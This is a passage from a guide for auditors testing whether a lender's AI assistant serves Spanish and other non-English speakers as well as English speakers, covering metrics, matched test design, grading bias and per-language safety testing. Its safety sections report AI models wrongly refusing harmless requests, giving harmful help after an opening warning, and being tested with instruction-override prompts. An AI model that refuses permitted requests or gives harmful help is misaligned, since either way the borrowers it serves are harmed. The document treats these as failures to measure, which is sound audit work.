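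For an auditor, the main weakness of *DEPART* is its limited evidence on writing. The researchers had results for written translations and summaries in only 12 languages, all Indian, and left them out of the main analysis. The evidence for the stable order is therefore strongest for the tests that least resemble a conversation with a borrower.

### A perfectly equal model can be a bad one

Researchers often describe the inequality between languages with a single number. One common choice is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. It is zero when every language gets the same score. The two models below are invented. The exam has four options per question, so guessing would earn about 25 percent.

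| | English | Spanish | Yoruba | Average | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 75% | 86.7% | 0.10 |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

Model B counts as perfectly equal because it is barely better than guessing in all three languages, but a Yoruba speaker would do better with Model A.

Uppadhyay and colleagues warn about this flaw, and their results include a milder case of it. Sarvam-30B averaged 35 percent on the knowledge benchmarks, compared with 56 percent for Aya Expanse 32B, yet it had the lower coefficient of variation (0.153 versus 0.180).

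One remedy is Sen's welfare index, which multiplies the average score by one minus the Gini coefficient, another measure of inequality. Model A has a Gini coefficient of about 0.05, so its index is about 82, while Model B's is 30. But the index doesn't show which languages score badly. An auditor would do better to set a minimum score for every language as well as a limit on the gap. An assistant that is equally bad in every language may not give rise to a disparate-impact claim, since it serves no group worse than another, but a hospital using it would still have to give patients meaningful access.

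Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, measure equality differently. They compare each model with what a typical model achieves on the same task in the same language. They estimate that typical score, which they call the performance potential, with the same kind of formula as *DEPART*, then divide the model's actual score by it:

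performance potential = overall average + language effect + task effect

performance realisation ratio = actual score ÷ performance potential

A ratio of 1.1 means that the model scored 10 percent higher than a typical model. The coefficient of variation of a model's ratios across languages and tasks measures how unequal the model is. The analysis covered 1,364 published scores for 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets.

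GPT-4 had a higher average ratio than mT5-Base and mBERT, two much smaller and older models, but its ratios varied more, so a better model can be less equal. Among OpenAI's models, newer ones were both better and more equal. The Claude table shows a similar pattern, with the smallest gaps in the most capable model. A lender that upgrades within one company's range will probably narrow its language gaps, but switching to a different kind of model may not narrow them.

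The ratio isn't a good test of discrimination. Suppose a typical model scores 80 in Spanish and 50 in Yoruba, and the lender's model scores 88 and 55. Its ratio is 1.1 in both languages, so it counts as perfectly equal despite a gap of 33 points. Hu and colleagues chose this definition deliberately. They call a model fair if it performs as well in every language as current resources realistically allow. That may be reasonable for judging a developer, but a wrong answer in Yoruba harms a borrower just as much when most other models would also have got it wrong.

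Their method is more useful for choosing languages. They also calculate a "language potential", which estimates how a typical model would do in a language on a typical task. This corrects for some languages appearing only in easy benchmarks. Haitian Creole, for instance, appeared only in XCOPA, a common-sense test on which GPT-4 scored 99.6 percent in English. A simple average put Haitian Creole among the ten best-served languages, but the corrected ranking put it 34th. An auditor working for a lender in Miami and relying on the simple average could have skipped Haitian Creole.

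The corrected rankings agreed well with rankings from two other collections of benchmarks, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. The data violated two of the method's statistical assumptions, so Hu and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to other models. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown that higher scores make a model more useful to the language's speakers.

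### Languages without scores and people who stay away

Global-MMLU doesn't cover Haitian Creole, Hmong or Navajo, all of which a US hospital or agency might need. For languages like these, an auditor can look at how much text exists online. In August 2026 the World Bank plotted the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses in it. A language with many speakers and few web pages may be poorly served by AI assistants, and the World Bank found that most such languages are those of low- and middle-income countries.

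But a language's share of web text doesn't measure accuracy, and it can exaggerate the problem. Bengali has well over 200 million speakers and a small share of the web, yet Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2 percent of its English score in Bengali and Haiku 5.5 reaches 95.4 percent. A small share of the web seems to be a better warning sign for small models than for the strongest ones.

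An auditor also needs to know how many people use each language, but the assistant's own logs may undercount them. After adjusting for wealth and population, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* that the share of people who use AI was about 20 percent lower than expected in countries where the main languages are low-resource. They suspect that people stay away because the answers are poor.

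*Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) lists costly internet connections and a lack of digital skills, alongside language, as reasons why poorer countries use AI less. These are comparisons between countries, so they may not apply exactly to immigrants in the United States. Still, a lender that sees only a few chats in Haitian Creole should check its interpreter bills and local census figures before deciding that few customers need the language.

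### A rule for choosing languages

An auditor can rank languages by multiplying three numbers:

priority = enquiries per year × expected extra failures per enquiry × stakes

The first number should include people who would use the assistant if it worked well in their language. The second is the expected gap in failures compared with English. The third is a weight for the harm a failure can do, such as 1 for an inconvenience, 2 for a cost the customer can recover, and 3 for the loss of a home, a car or an important benefit. The table applies the rule to the lender, using invented figures.

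| Language and subject | Enquiries per year | Expected extra failures per 100 | Stakes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, hardship plans | 8,000 | 2 | 3 | 480 |
| Spanish, branch hours | 15,000 | 2 | 1 | 300 |
| Haitian Creole, hardship plans | 500 | 12 | 3 | 180 |
| Vietnamese, hardship plans | 900 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Yoruba, hardship plans | 60 | 15 | 3 | 27 |

The auditor should base the expected gap on the developer's score for the exact model, converted into wrong answers. If there is no score for a language, the auditor can use the score for another language in the same resource tier, preferably one with the same script and family. The expected gap should never be below about 2 in 100, even if the published score is excellent, because no benchmark can detect a fault in the lender's own documents. In the earlier example, the Spanish answers failed 15 points more often than the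 English ones, a gap that no one could have predicted from a Spanish score of 99.8 percent.

The stakes weights are judgements, and changing them can reorder the list. An auditor who thinks losing a home is a hundred times worse than hearing the wrong opening hours should use 100 instead of 3, which would move branch hours to the bottom.

The rule largely overlaps with the first three factors in the federal guidance that the Justice Department withdrew in 2025. The auditor can use the fourth factor, the organisation's resources, to decide how far down the list to go.

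Multiplying by the number of enquiries pushes small groups to the bottom, even when each person in them faces a high risk. A Yoruba speaker who asks about a hardship plan is more than seven times as likely as a Spanish speaker to get an extra failure. The auditor should therefore also give at least a short test to any language with at least 10 expected extra failures per 100 on a highest-stakes question, however few people use it. This matters most for a hospital, which owes meaningful access to each patient. If the lender can't afford even a short test in Yoruba, it can send Yoruba-speaking customers to a telephone interpreter and record the expected gap as its reason.

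## Building a matched test of the service in two languages

After choosing a language, the auditor uses a matched test to find out whether the service is worse in it. The auditor asks the same question in both languages and grades both answers against the same reference answer. A mistake at any stage can produce a false gap between the languages or hide a real one.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit of election information, is a useful example because it did many things well and a few badly. In June, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research organisation, asked six chatbots about voting in ten US states. It wrote 15 information questions for each state, so each chatbot answered 150 in English and 150 in Spanish. Like the lender's borrower, a voter who asks how to vote by mail needs every step and every deadline, and she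 may lose something valuable if the answer leaves one out.

The share of answers that were complete and accurate fell from 71 percent in English to 55 percent in Spanish. The drop was 7 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 10 for xAI's Grok, 14 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and more than 20 each for Meta's Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini. One passage in the study gives the overall gap as 14 points, but that looks like an error because the six drops average about 16. Omissions and vague answers accounted for about 64 percent of the overall drop. The share of outdated or wrong answers rose from 12 to 18 percent. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer, so an auditor can't find missing steps by counting words.

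The researchers also asked five loaded questions per state, such as why Michigan is against cleaning its voter rolls. The gap almost vanished on these questions, with the chatbots rejecting the false claim in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones. The scoring may partly explain this, because answers earned credit for rejecting the claim, not for listing every step of a procedure. Missing steps, the main weakness of the Spanish answers, therefore hardly affected the scores.

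### Collect questions that people really ask

De la Fuente and colleagues wrote questions to imitate voters and consulted current and former election officials about them, which was sensible for outsiders. The lender can do better because it has chat logs, complaint letters and notes from its old telephone service. Its auditor should remove names and account numbers but keep the customers' wording, including missing accents and English terms in Spanish sentences.

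Polished test questions can miss some kinds of failure. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) used real questions to a chatbot in Nepal. Most users typed Nepali in Latin letters, but the chatbot mostly replied in Devanagari, the usual script for Nepali. In about a tenth of all exchanges, the user asked in Nepali and the chatbot answered in English. A test made up only of polished questions in Devanagari might have missed both problems.

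Some questions should be written first in Spanish. If the auditor translates everything from English, the test covers what English speakers worry about and may miss other questions, such as whether money a borrower sends to relatives abroad counts as an expense. The auditor can report the gap separately for questions first written in each language. If the gap is much larger for the Spanish ones, a test made only of translations from English would have understated the problem.

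Every question still needs a counterpart in the other language. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used questions from the BBC's regional services, and every model scored lowest in Hindi. But BBC Hindi carried more stories on local affairs, transport and education, which the models handled badly in every language. Comparing scores within a topic narrowed the Hindi gap but did not close it. An auditor who took Spanish questions from one month's complaints and English ones from another's would have the same difficulty separating the effect of topic from the effect of language.

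The set should also include broad questions, because a borrower who doesn't know that the lender wants proof of income can't ask about it by name. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but a ballot without it can still count if the signature matches. When the ISD researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and 4 of those explained the signature check.

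### Write the reference answers before seeing any output

A reference answer lists what a complete reply must contain. The auditor should write it from official sources, which for the lender means the current plan rules, not the marketing page. It should be written before grading any replies, because a fluent reply can persuade a grader that a missing step wasn't important.

De la Fuente and colleagues compiled their reference answers before grading, mostly from state and local election websites. The reference answers included everything a voter would need, such as deadlines, exceptions and pending changes in the law. But graders could give an answer the top grade if it was complete "for what the question asks", a narrower standard. They had to decide case by case which omissions counted, and they could decide differently for Spanish answers than for English ones.

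The auditor can remove most of that discretion by marking each element as required or optional. For the hardship plan, the five steps and the deadline would be required, and the history of the programme would be optional. An answer passes if it has all the required elements and no false statements. The auditor should also record which elements are missing. If 35 of 40 failed Spanish answers leave out proof of income, the lender can start by fixing that omission.

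The test also needs a separate count of omissions, because an average quality score can hide them. *MIRA* (2026), a medical test in English and Chinese, includes such a count. Llama3-Med42-8B, a specialised medical model, had severe omissions of important information in 45 percent of its Chinese answers and 24 percent of its English ones. HuatuoGPT-3-32B, another specialised medical model, had them in 7 percent of its Chinese answers and 9 percent of its English ones.

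When a reference answer is wrong, nearly every system usually fails the question in both languages. The auditor should then recheck the source before blaming the systems, though the reference answer may turn out to be right. In Arizona, five of the six chatbots answered that voters had five business days to fix a mismatched signature, but ISD's reference answer was correct because a temporary law had changed the limit to five calendar days.

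### Make both versions ask for the same thing

Machine translation is the cheapest way to produce the Spanish questions and is now usually good, but it can still distort a test. *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical questions in nine languages, started from machine translations that experts rated above 4.7 out of 5 on average. The experts changed only about 5 percent of the words, yet their revisions changed models' measured accuracy by an average of roughly 4 to 6 points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down. Spanish needed the fewest changes, about 1 percent of words, so the risk is smaller for the lender's first test than for a later one in Hmong.

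A common safeguard is back-translation, in which a second person translates the question back into the original language and someone compares the result with the original. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this method for English and Chinese and found about 97 percent of the items equivalent at the first attempt. Back-translation catches changes of meaning but not stilted wording, because a stiff, literal translation often translates back into the original wording. The auditor should also ask a native speaker who hasn't seen the English version to explain what the question is asking.

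The ISD question lists show why somebody should compare the final versions line by line. Seven Spanish questions leave out a follow-up that the English versions include. The English question for Michigan asks whether people can vote by mail and whether they must request a ballot before every election, while the Spanish one asks only whether they can vote by mail. Two more Spanish questions don't name the state, although the software gave most of the chatbots a location. If a Spanish answer omits a detail, it is unclear whether the chatbot left it out or the question didn't ask for it.

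This flaw can't explain the whole gap. Nine questions put to six chatbots produce 54 answers, or 6 percent of the 900 Spanish ones. Even if all 54 failed only because of the wording, they would account for 6 of the 16 points, and the real effect is probably much smaller. The flaw matters more for individual questions, such as the one about voting by mail, which is the audit's most striking example. Complete answers to it were 35 points less common in Spanish, but two of the ten states had mismatched versions of the question.

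### Test the product that customers use

A tester can send questions straight to a model through the developer's programming interface (API), which is fast and easy to repeat. But customers use an app or a website, where the company may have added instructions, filters and documents. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of the six chatbots through an API, with web search switched on. Meta offered no comparable access, so analysts typed the questions into its chatbot by hand and used a reset command to clear its memory after each question. They couldn't be sure the command cleared everything.

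These choices weaken any ranking that includes Muse Spark. They affect the language comparison less, because each chatbot received its English and Spanish questions by the same route. But the API results wouldn't show a safeguard that an app applies in only one language, such as a filter that recognises English questions about voting and sends people to an official website.

The lender's auditor can avoid this uncertainty by opening test accounts and using the live assistant, with the lender's own instructions and documents behind it. If manual testing is too slow, she can run most questions through an API and repeat perhaps 30 of them in the app. If the two sets of answers differ in substance, the API isn't a fair substitute.

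She should also write down the date, the settings and the name of the model. The model's name isn't always available. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* tested Microsoft Copilot in May 2026, when Copilot's "Smart" mode didn't show which model it was using. A lender should be able to get this information from its vendor, and it should insist on being told about changes.

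Recording whether the assistant searched for information can help find the cause of a gap. In the ISD audit, when answers to information questions cited no source, only a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The researchers think the chatbot probably hadn't searched the web in those cases. If the lender's assistant opens the hardship guide for English questions but often answers Spanish ones without it, changing its instructions might fix much of the problem.

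The ISD researchers asked each question without any follow-up, but a real customer might continue the conversation. The auditor can imitate this by adding one fixed follow-up in both languages, such as "Is there anything else I need to do?" If the first answer left out a step, the second may include it. The first answer still counts as incomplete, since many customers won't think to ask, but the follow-up shows how easily a customer could get the missing information.

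### Ask each question several times

An assistant normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a complete answer one time and an incomplete one the next. Coşkun, Karaman and colleagues (2026), in *Information Quality and Semantic Stability of AI Chatbot Responses*, asked seven chatbots about dentures in Turkish and English. The content of the answers varied between sessions and between Turkish questions that meant the same thing.

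The ISD researchers asked each question once per chatbot and language. If a chatbot gives a complete answer to some question half the time in either language, a single pair of answers will disagree half the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), and each disagreement will look like a language gap. Across hundreds of questions these chance differences mostly cancel out, so the overall fall of 16 points is much more reliable than the result for any one question. The reliability of the state figures is somewhere in between. Minnesota had the widest gap, from 77 to 50 percent, but with only 90 answers in each language.

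Five runs per question, spread over several days, would be reasonable for the lender. The auditor should alternate the languages, because an update halfway through could otherwise affect only one of them. Repetition also helps explain errors. If all five Spanish answers omit the proof of income, the Spanish guide may not mention it. If only two omit it, the assistant probably has the information but uses it inconsistently. The auditor still needs a wide range of questions, since asking one question 50 times reveals little about the rest of the service.

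### Grade blind, and to one standard

Graders shouldn't know which product wrote an answer, because they may expect more of a famous one. If the lender is comparing its current assistant with a possible replacement, someone should remove names, logos and distinctive formatting from the answers before grading.

The ISD audit fell short of this for the loaded questions, which a language model graded. The researchers told the model to ignore the column naming each chatbot, when they could have hidden it. They also told the model what mix of grades to expect. For the information questions, a model first flagged possible omissions, and seven analysts then assigned the grades. Flagging saves time, but people tend to follow flags, so if the model flagged Spanish answers more readily, the analysts could have graded those answers more strictly.

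Graders can see which language an answer is in. A partial solution is to have a translator put a sample of the Spanish answers into English and mix them with the original English ones. The graders can then judge the content of each answer without knowing its original language. They can't judge tone this way, and the translator must not fill in steps missing from the Spanish.

The grading rules also have to separate content from style. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reports a survey in which the most common view among respondents who left relevant comments was that medical content should stay the same across languages, while the way of communicating it may change. The same distinction works for loans. A Spanish answer can be warmer, use different examples or give the number of the Spanish telephone line, but it can't leave out a step that the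 English answer includes.

### Check that the graders are equally strict

Even careful people may grade one language more harshly. A former translator grading the Spanish answers might mark down clumsy sentences that an English grader would overlook.

De la Fuente and colleagues did check for this. They chose the 25 questions where the grades for English and Spanish answers differed most and had analysts compare all 300 answers side by side. This is a good way to find grade gaps that the answers don't justify, but it skips questions where the two languages got similar grades, so it would miss Spanish answers that a lenient grader had let through. Choosing the largest gaps also favours questions where a single run happened to go badly in one language. The researchers separately rechecked 300 answers for consistency, but published neither an agreement rate nor the number of grades they changed.

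The direction of their result is still believable, because all six chatbots did worse in Spanish, but the size of the gap is less certain. ISD offers its data to researchers on request, so someone else could regrade a random sample of pairs to test the strictness of the grading more fairly.

An auditor can measure strictness directly by planting answers. She writes, say, 100 answers in English, half of them complete and half missing a required step, and has a professional translate them into Spanish. She mixes them in with the real answers. Graders who apply the same standard should pass the same planted answers in both languages. If they don't, she can correct the results. The share of real answers that graders pass is made up of complete answers they rightly pass and incomplete ones they wrongly pass:

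share passed = true share × right-pass rate + (1 − true share) × wrong-pass rate

Rearranging this gives the true share of complete answers:

true share = (share passed − wrong-pass rate) ÷ (right-pass rate − wrong-pass rate)

In this invented example, graders passed 90 percent of the lender's real English answers and 75 percent of its Spanish ones. The table shows two possible results for the Spanish graders.

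| Graders | Right-pass rate | Wrong-pass rate | Share passed | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 10% | 90% | 90.9% |
| Spanish, if too strict | 90% | 10% | 75% | 81.3% |
| Spanish, if too lenient | 98% | 30% | 75% | 66.2% |

The apparent gap of 15 points is really about 10 if the Spanish graders were too strict and about 25 if they were too lenient. With only 50 planted answers of each kind, the correction is rough, but it's far better than assuming that the graders agree.

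### How far to trust a model as the grader

The lender's test could easily produce thousands of answers. A language model could grade that many quickly, but it may also be less accurate in one language than in the other.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave automatic graders the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Although the content was the same, average scores from ordinary language models differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a five-point scale. The graders tended to be more generous in languages with less training text. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic got the highest scores, while English, French and Italian were near the bottom. Such grading would hide a language gap, because the languages that assistants handle worst would get the most lenient marks.

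Researchers often validate a grader by checking whether it picks the better of two answers in the same language, which doesn't reveal this problem. These graders mostly did so more than 90 percent of the time. But with a single pass mark, specialised scoring models still accepted up to 43 percentage points more answers in one language than in another. Adjusting the pass mark for each language removed about 61 percent of that difference on average. Spanish was close to English, near the strict end of the scale, so the distortion is probably smaller for the lender's English and Spanish test than for one in English and Hindi.

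The bias doesn't always favour the weaker language. *HealMed* compared a model's grades with those of medical experts on 45 written answers in each of three languages. The model's average score nearly matched the experts' in Thai, but was 0.44 points lower in Chinese and 0.76 points lower in Japanese. In Japanese, its scores for individual answers were also almost unrelated to the experts' scores. An auditor therefore can't correct a model's grades by subtracting a standard amount for leniency.

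According to *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), changing only the language reversed a grader's verdict 10 to 14 percent of the time. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that GPT-4o preferred machine-translated text to human writing, most strongly in low-resource languages. If the lender's assistant writes in English and a program translates its answers, a grader with this bias might reward the stiff phrasing that puts customers off.

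Many researchers skip the check that would expose such errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model graders in this kind of work. In 23 of them, the researchers had compared the grader with people or with agreed answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a grader for five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English.

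The graders in these studies aren't the strongest models of December 2026, and newer ones may be fairer. The lender can check the model it plans to use by having it grade the planted answers. A narrow question, such as whether an answer mentions proof of income, also leaves less room for bias than asking for a mark out of five. If the model passes this test in both languages, it can grade most of the answers while bilingual staff check a random sample from each language. If it fails in Spanish, people should do the Spanish grading.

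### Earlier election answers and recent health advice

In a well-known predecessor to the ISD audit, two non-profit newsrooms, Proof News and Factchequeado, tested popular AI models before the 2024 presidential election with a research group at the Institute for Advanced Study. They found wrong information in more than half of the Spanish answers and 43 percent of the English ones. Salomon and Burke (2024), in *Latino voters say they're being targeted by AI-generated ads in Spanish*, reported that Anthropic's Claude, asked in Spanish about "federal only" voters in Arizona, sent the user to election authorities in "your country or region", such as Mexico or Venezuela. Claude apparently treated Spanish as a sign that the voter lived abroad. A lender's auditor should look for the same mistake, for example in answers that describe Mexican banking rules.

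In the 2026 audit, outdated or wrong answers were far rarer, at 18 percent in Spanish and 12 percent in English, and omissions had become the main difference. The drop fits the general improvement in models, but it isn't an exact measure of progress because the two tests used different questions and grading rules. In 2024, Meta's spokesman responded that Llama 3, which got nearly two-thirds of the Spanish answers wrong, was meant for developers to build other products. That reply is harder to make when the test uses the company's live product.

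Omissions also stand out in *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of health advice published in October. It tested six leading models on 36 questions about a disease that destroys the hip joint. Three specialists adapted the English questions into Chinese. Two specialists graded each answer against a list of essential points fixed in advance, without knowing which model had written it.

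The typical answer got full marks for accuracy in both languages, and none was seriously unsafe. But minor safety-related omissions rose from 1 answer in 36 in English to 5 in 36 in Chinese for both ChatGPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Across all six models, they rose from 8 in 216 to 16 in 216. The counts are small and the researchers asked each question only once, through APIs, so the increase may partly be chance. A hospital that graded only accuracy would have seen almost no difference between the languages.

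Tests with short answers tend to find no gap. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol got 171 of 172 specialist exam questions right in Spanish and the same number in English. Wu and colleagues asked 11 models yes-or-no health questions in May 2025 and found no significant overall difference between English and Chinese. Results are mixed when chatbots have to give full advice. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice for patients* found harmful or contradictory advice in 19 of 138 Arabic answers and 11 of 138 English ones, although the overall effect of language wasn't statistically significant.

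## Testing refusals and safeguards in each language

Safety is part of the service a borrower receives, and a test that only looks for missing steps won't measure it. Suppose three borrowers write to the assistant in Spanish. One asks how to stop an automatic payment, and the assistant refuses to answer. Another writes that her family would be better off without her, and it replies with the list of documents for a hardship plan. It wrongly tells the third that she can ignore a court summons. If the assistant handles the same messages properly in English, all three borrowers have received worse service in Spanish.

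The matched test should catch the advice about the summons, since the question was harmless and the answer was wrong. To find the other failures, an auditor needs four more measures in each language. The first two are the share of harmful requests that the assistant helps with and the share of harmless requests that it refuses. For the other two, graders judge whether the assistant notices a crisis and refers the person to help they can use, and whether it is equally courteous and frank in every language.

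### A language can look safer because the assistant refuses more

An assistant that refused every message would never give a harmful answer, but it would be useless. The rate of helping with harmful requests and the rate of refusing harmless ones therefore mean little without each other. Suppose the lender's English assistant helps with 8 percent of harmful test requests and refuses 4 percent of harmless ones. The Spanish assistant uses the same model, but a crude filter blocks a random quarter of the messages the English assistant would have answered.

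| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 8% | 6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 28% |

Harmful answers fall to 6 percent in Spanish (8 × 0.75), while false refusals rise to 28 percent (4 + 0.25 × 96). An auditor who reported only the rate of harmful answers would call the Spanish service safer, although the filter blocks dangerous and innocent requests at the same rate.

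The filter's tradeoff is even worse in practice because hardly any borrowers ask for anything dangerous. If 8 of the lender's 8,000 Spanish hardship questions in a year were harmful, the filter would prevent about one harmful answer every six years and cause about 1,900 extra false refusals every year.

A much milder version of this pattern appears in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A system card is a developer's report on a model and its test results. Anthropic tested the model on clearly harmful requests and on harmless ones about sensitive subjects.

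| Language | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% |
| Chinese | 0.36% | 0.56% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% |

Arabic has the best score in the first column but the worst in the second, with the model refusing harmless requests about three times as often as in English. In Russian, the model gave fewer harmful answers than in English without refusing more harmless requests, so greater safety apparently does not require extra refusals. All these rates are low, though, and the card gives no margins of error for individual languages.

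Spanish isn't in the table because Anthropic didn't include it in this test. Spanish also isn't among the seven languages in the equivalent tests of Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Fable 5.1 in September. A US lender therefore can't find the result it most needs in any of these three cards.

The two later cards also give these rates only for all seven languages together. According to Anthropic's September *System Card*, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.53 percent of harmful requests on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. If each language had the same number of requests, the model could have reached that figure by responding harmlessly to every request in six languages and harmfully to 3.3 percent of requests in the seventh.

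The consumer service also runs with safety instructions that Anthropic wrote. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 through its programming interface without those instructions, harmful answers rose from 0.47 to 5.33 percent, while false refusals fell from 0.34 percent to zero. Anthropic grades this test strictly, counting as harmful some answers that discourage drug use but include practical detail. Still, a lender that buys the model through the interface has to write its own instructions, which will partly determine both rates. If the lender tests its instructions only in English, it won't know whether they work as well in Spanish.

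OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. This headline result isn't broken down by language.

### Counting false refusals

Outright refusals have become rare in some recent models. *HealMed*, the medical test in nine languages, counted answers that declined to help and gave no useful information. The older GPT-4o refused 8 of 400 questions in Zulu, 6 of 400 in Swahili and none in English. GPT-5.4 refused about 2 of 3,600 across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. This narrow definition leaves out vague answers that avoid the question, which would be just as useless to a borrower.

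*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports less reassuring results for Spanish. Open models asked to rewrite hateful text in civil language wrongly refused substantially more often in Spanish. Longer sentences didn't explain the difference, and the researchers suspect informal wording or idioms. A lender's assistant has little reason to rewrite hate speech, but worried borrowers do write informally, so its test questions should include informal wording.

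Software that counts refusals can also miss them in other languages. One widely used tool looked for English phrases. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) extended it to French and German by collecting phrases that models had used, which is safer than translating the English list. The lender's assistant may not decline in Spanish with a literal translation of "I can't help with that". It might suggest something else, or advise the borrower against her idea, without saying no.

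The harmless questions should sound a little suspicious, since an assistant is likely to get those wrong. For the lender, they could include how to stop a debt collector from calling, how to take a former husband off a loan, or what happens if a borrower leaves the country. Each needs a harmful counterpart, such as how to take out a loan in a former husband's name. An assistant that treats both questions alike in Spanish is probably reacting to the topic rather than to what the borrower wants.

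### The safety institutes' joint test

Safeguards have at times been weaker in some languages than in English. Governments tested this in a joint exercise dated February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

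*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override a model's instructions. A third model graded the answers first, but human graders decided the final grades.

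On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent, but the results don't show which model got which score. Other languages tended to score slightly below English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percent. On privacy, though, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 percent for one model and about 14 percent for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points on a single type of harm, so a lender's choice of model could matter more than the language.

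An "acceptable" answer had to be relevant as well as safe, which makes the percentages harder to interpret. One Telugu answer, for example, switched into English and gave unrelated, invented facts. That is bad service, but it isn't dangerous in the way instructions for a crime are. An auditor should record unintelligible answers separately from harmful ones. Graders should also read each answer to the end, because failed answers often opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway.

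Whether a request is harmful can depend on the country. The Canadian team judged Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* expired in 2016. A prompt meant to test for copyright violations was therefore legitimate, and refusing it would have been a mistake. The lender's auditor should likewise check that each "harmful" financial request is actually harmful under US law.

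The exercise provides little evidence about the models a lender would buy today. It covered two fairly small models, the reported results come from a single run, and most languages had few graders. Its main findings also describe the quality of refusals but don't give a false-refusal rate for each language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) listed one later joint exercise, on AI agents in July 2025, and found none published since.

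*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a more recent and even smaller test, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 out of 375 (9.3 percent) in Bengali, Hindi, Swahili, Tagalog and Yoruba. Software did both the translating and the grading, so errors in either could have affected the gap. The study is a good reason to test a cheap model in these languages, but it doesn't show how a leading model would perform.

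Evidence is also scarce outside government tests. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a 2025 review of nearly 300 publications on language-model safety, which found a growing gap between research on English and on other languages. The same review found that even languages with plenty of digital text get little attention, according to *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026). Another 2025 survey, cited in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), found that 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

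### When a separate filter makes the decision

Many deployers add a guardrail, a second program that checks messages or answers and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. A guardrail that works less well in Spanish than in English can create a gap even if the main model treats both languages equally.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, tested five general models as filters for unsafe content in 18 languages. They used the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of unsafe items the filter catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct).

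F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect filter scores 1. On a standard set of prompts, GPT-5.2 scored 0.88 in English, 0.86 in Spanish and between 0.84 and 0.87 in the other languages. The gaps were much wider on a second set, which the researchers generated from particular countries' AI rules and safety guidelines. When GPT-5.2 judged answers from that set, it scored 0.76 in English, 0.68 in Spanish and 0.55 in both Arabic and Hindi.

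The second set may show that the filter handles rules from outside the English-speaking world less well. But the Arabic items may also have been harder, as with exams written for one region. A US lender should care more about whether the filter applies the same US rules in every language, and testing that requires matched items.

F1 also hides the difference between missing unsafe messages and blocking safe ones, which is the distinction that matters most to a borrower. A filter that catches 90 percent of unsafe messages but is right in only 60 percent of its alarms scores 0.72, the same as a filter with those two figures reversed. The first would block many more innocent borrowers. The lender should ask the guardrail's vendor for both error rates in each language, then test the guardrail and assistant together, because customers always use them together.

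### Messages from someone in crisis

People in despair over debts they can't pay sometimes write to a lender. A good reply addresses the danger to the borrower before the loan, stays short, and explains how to reach a person who speaks the borrower's language.

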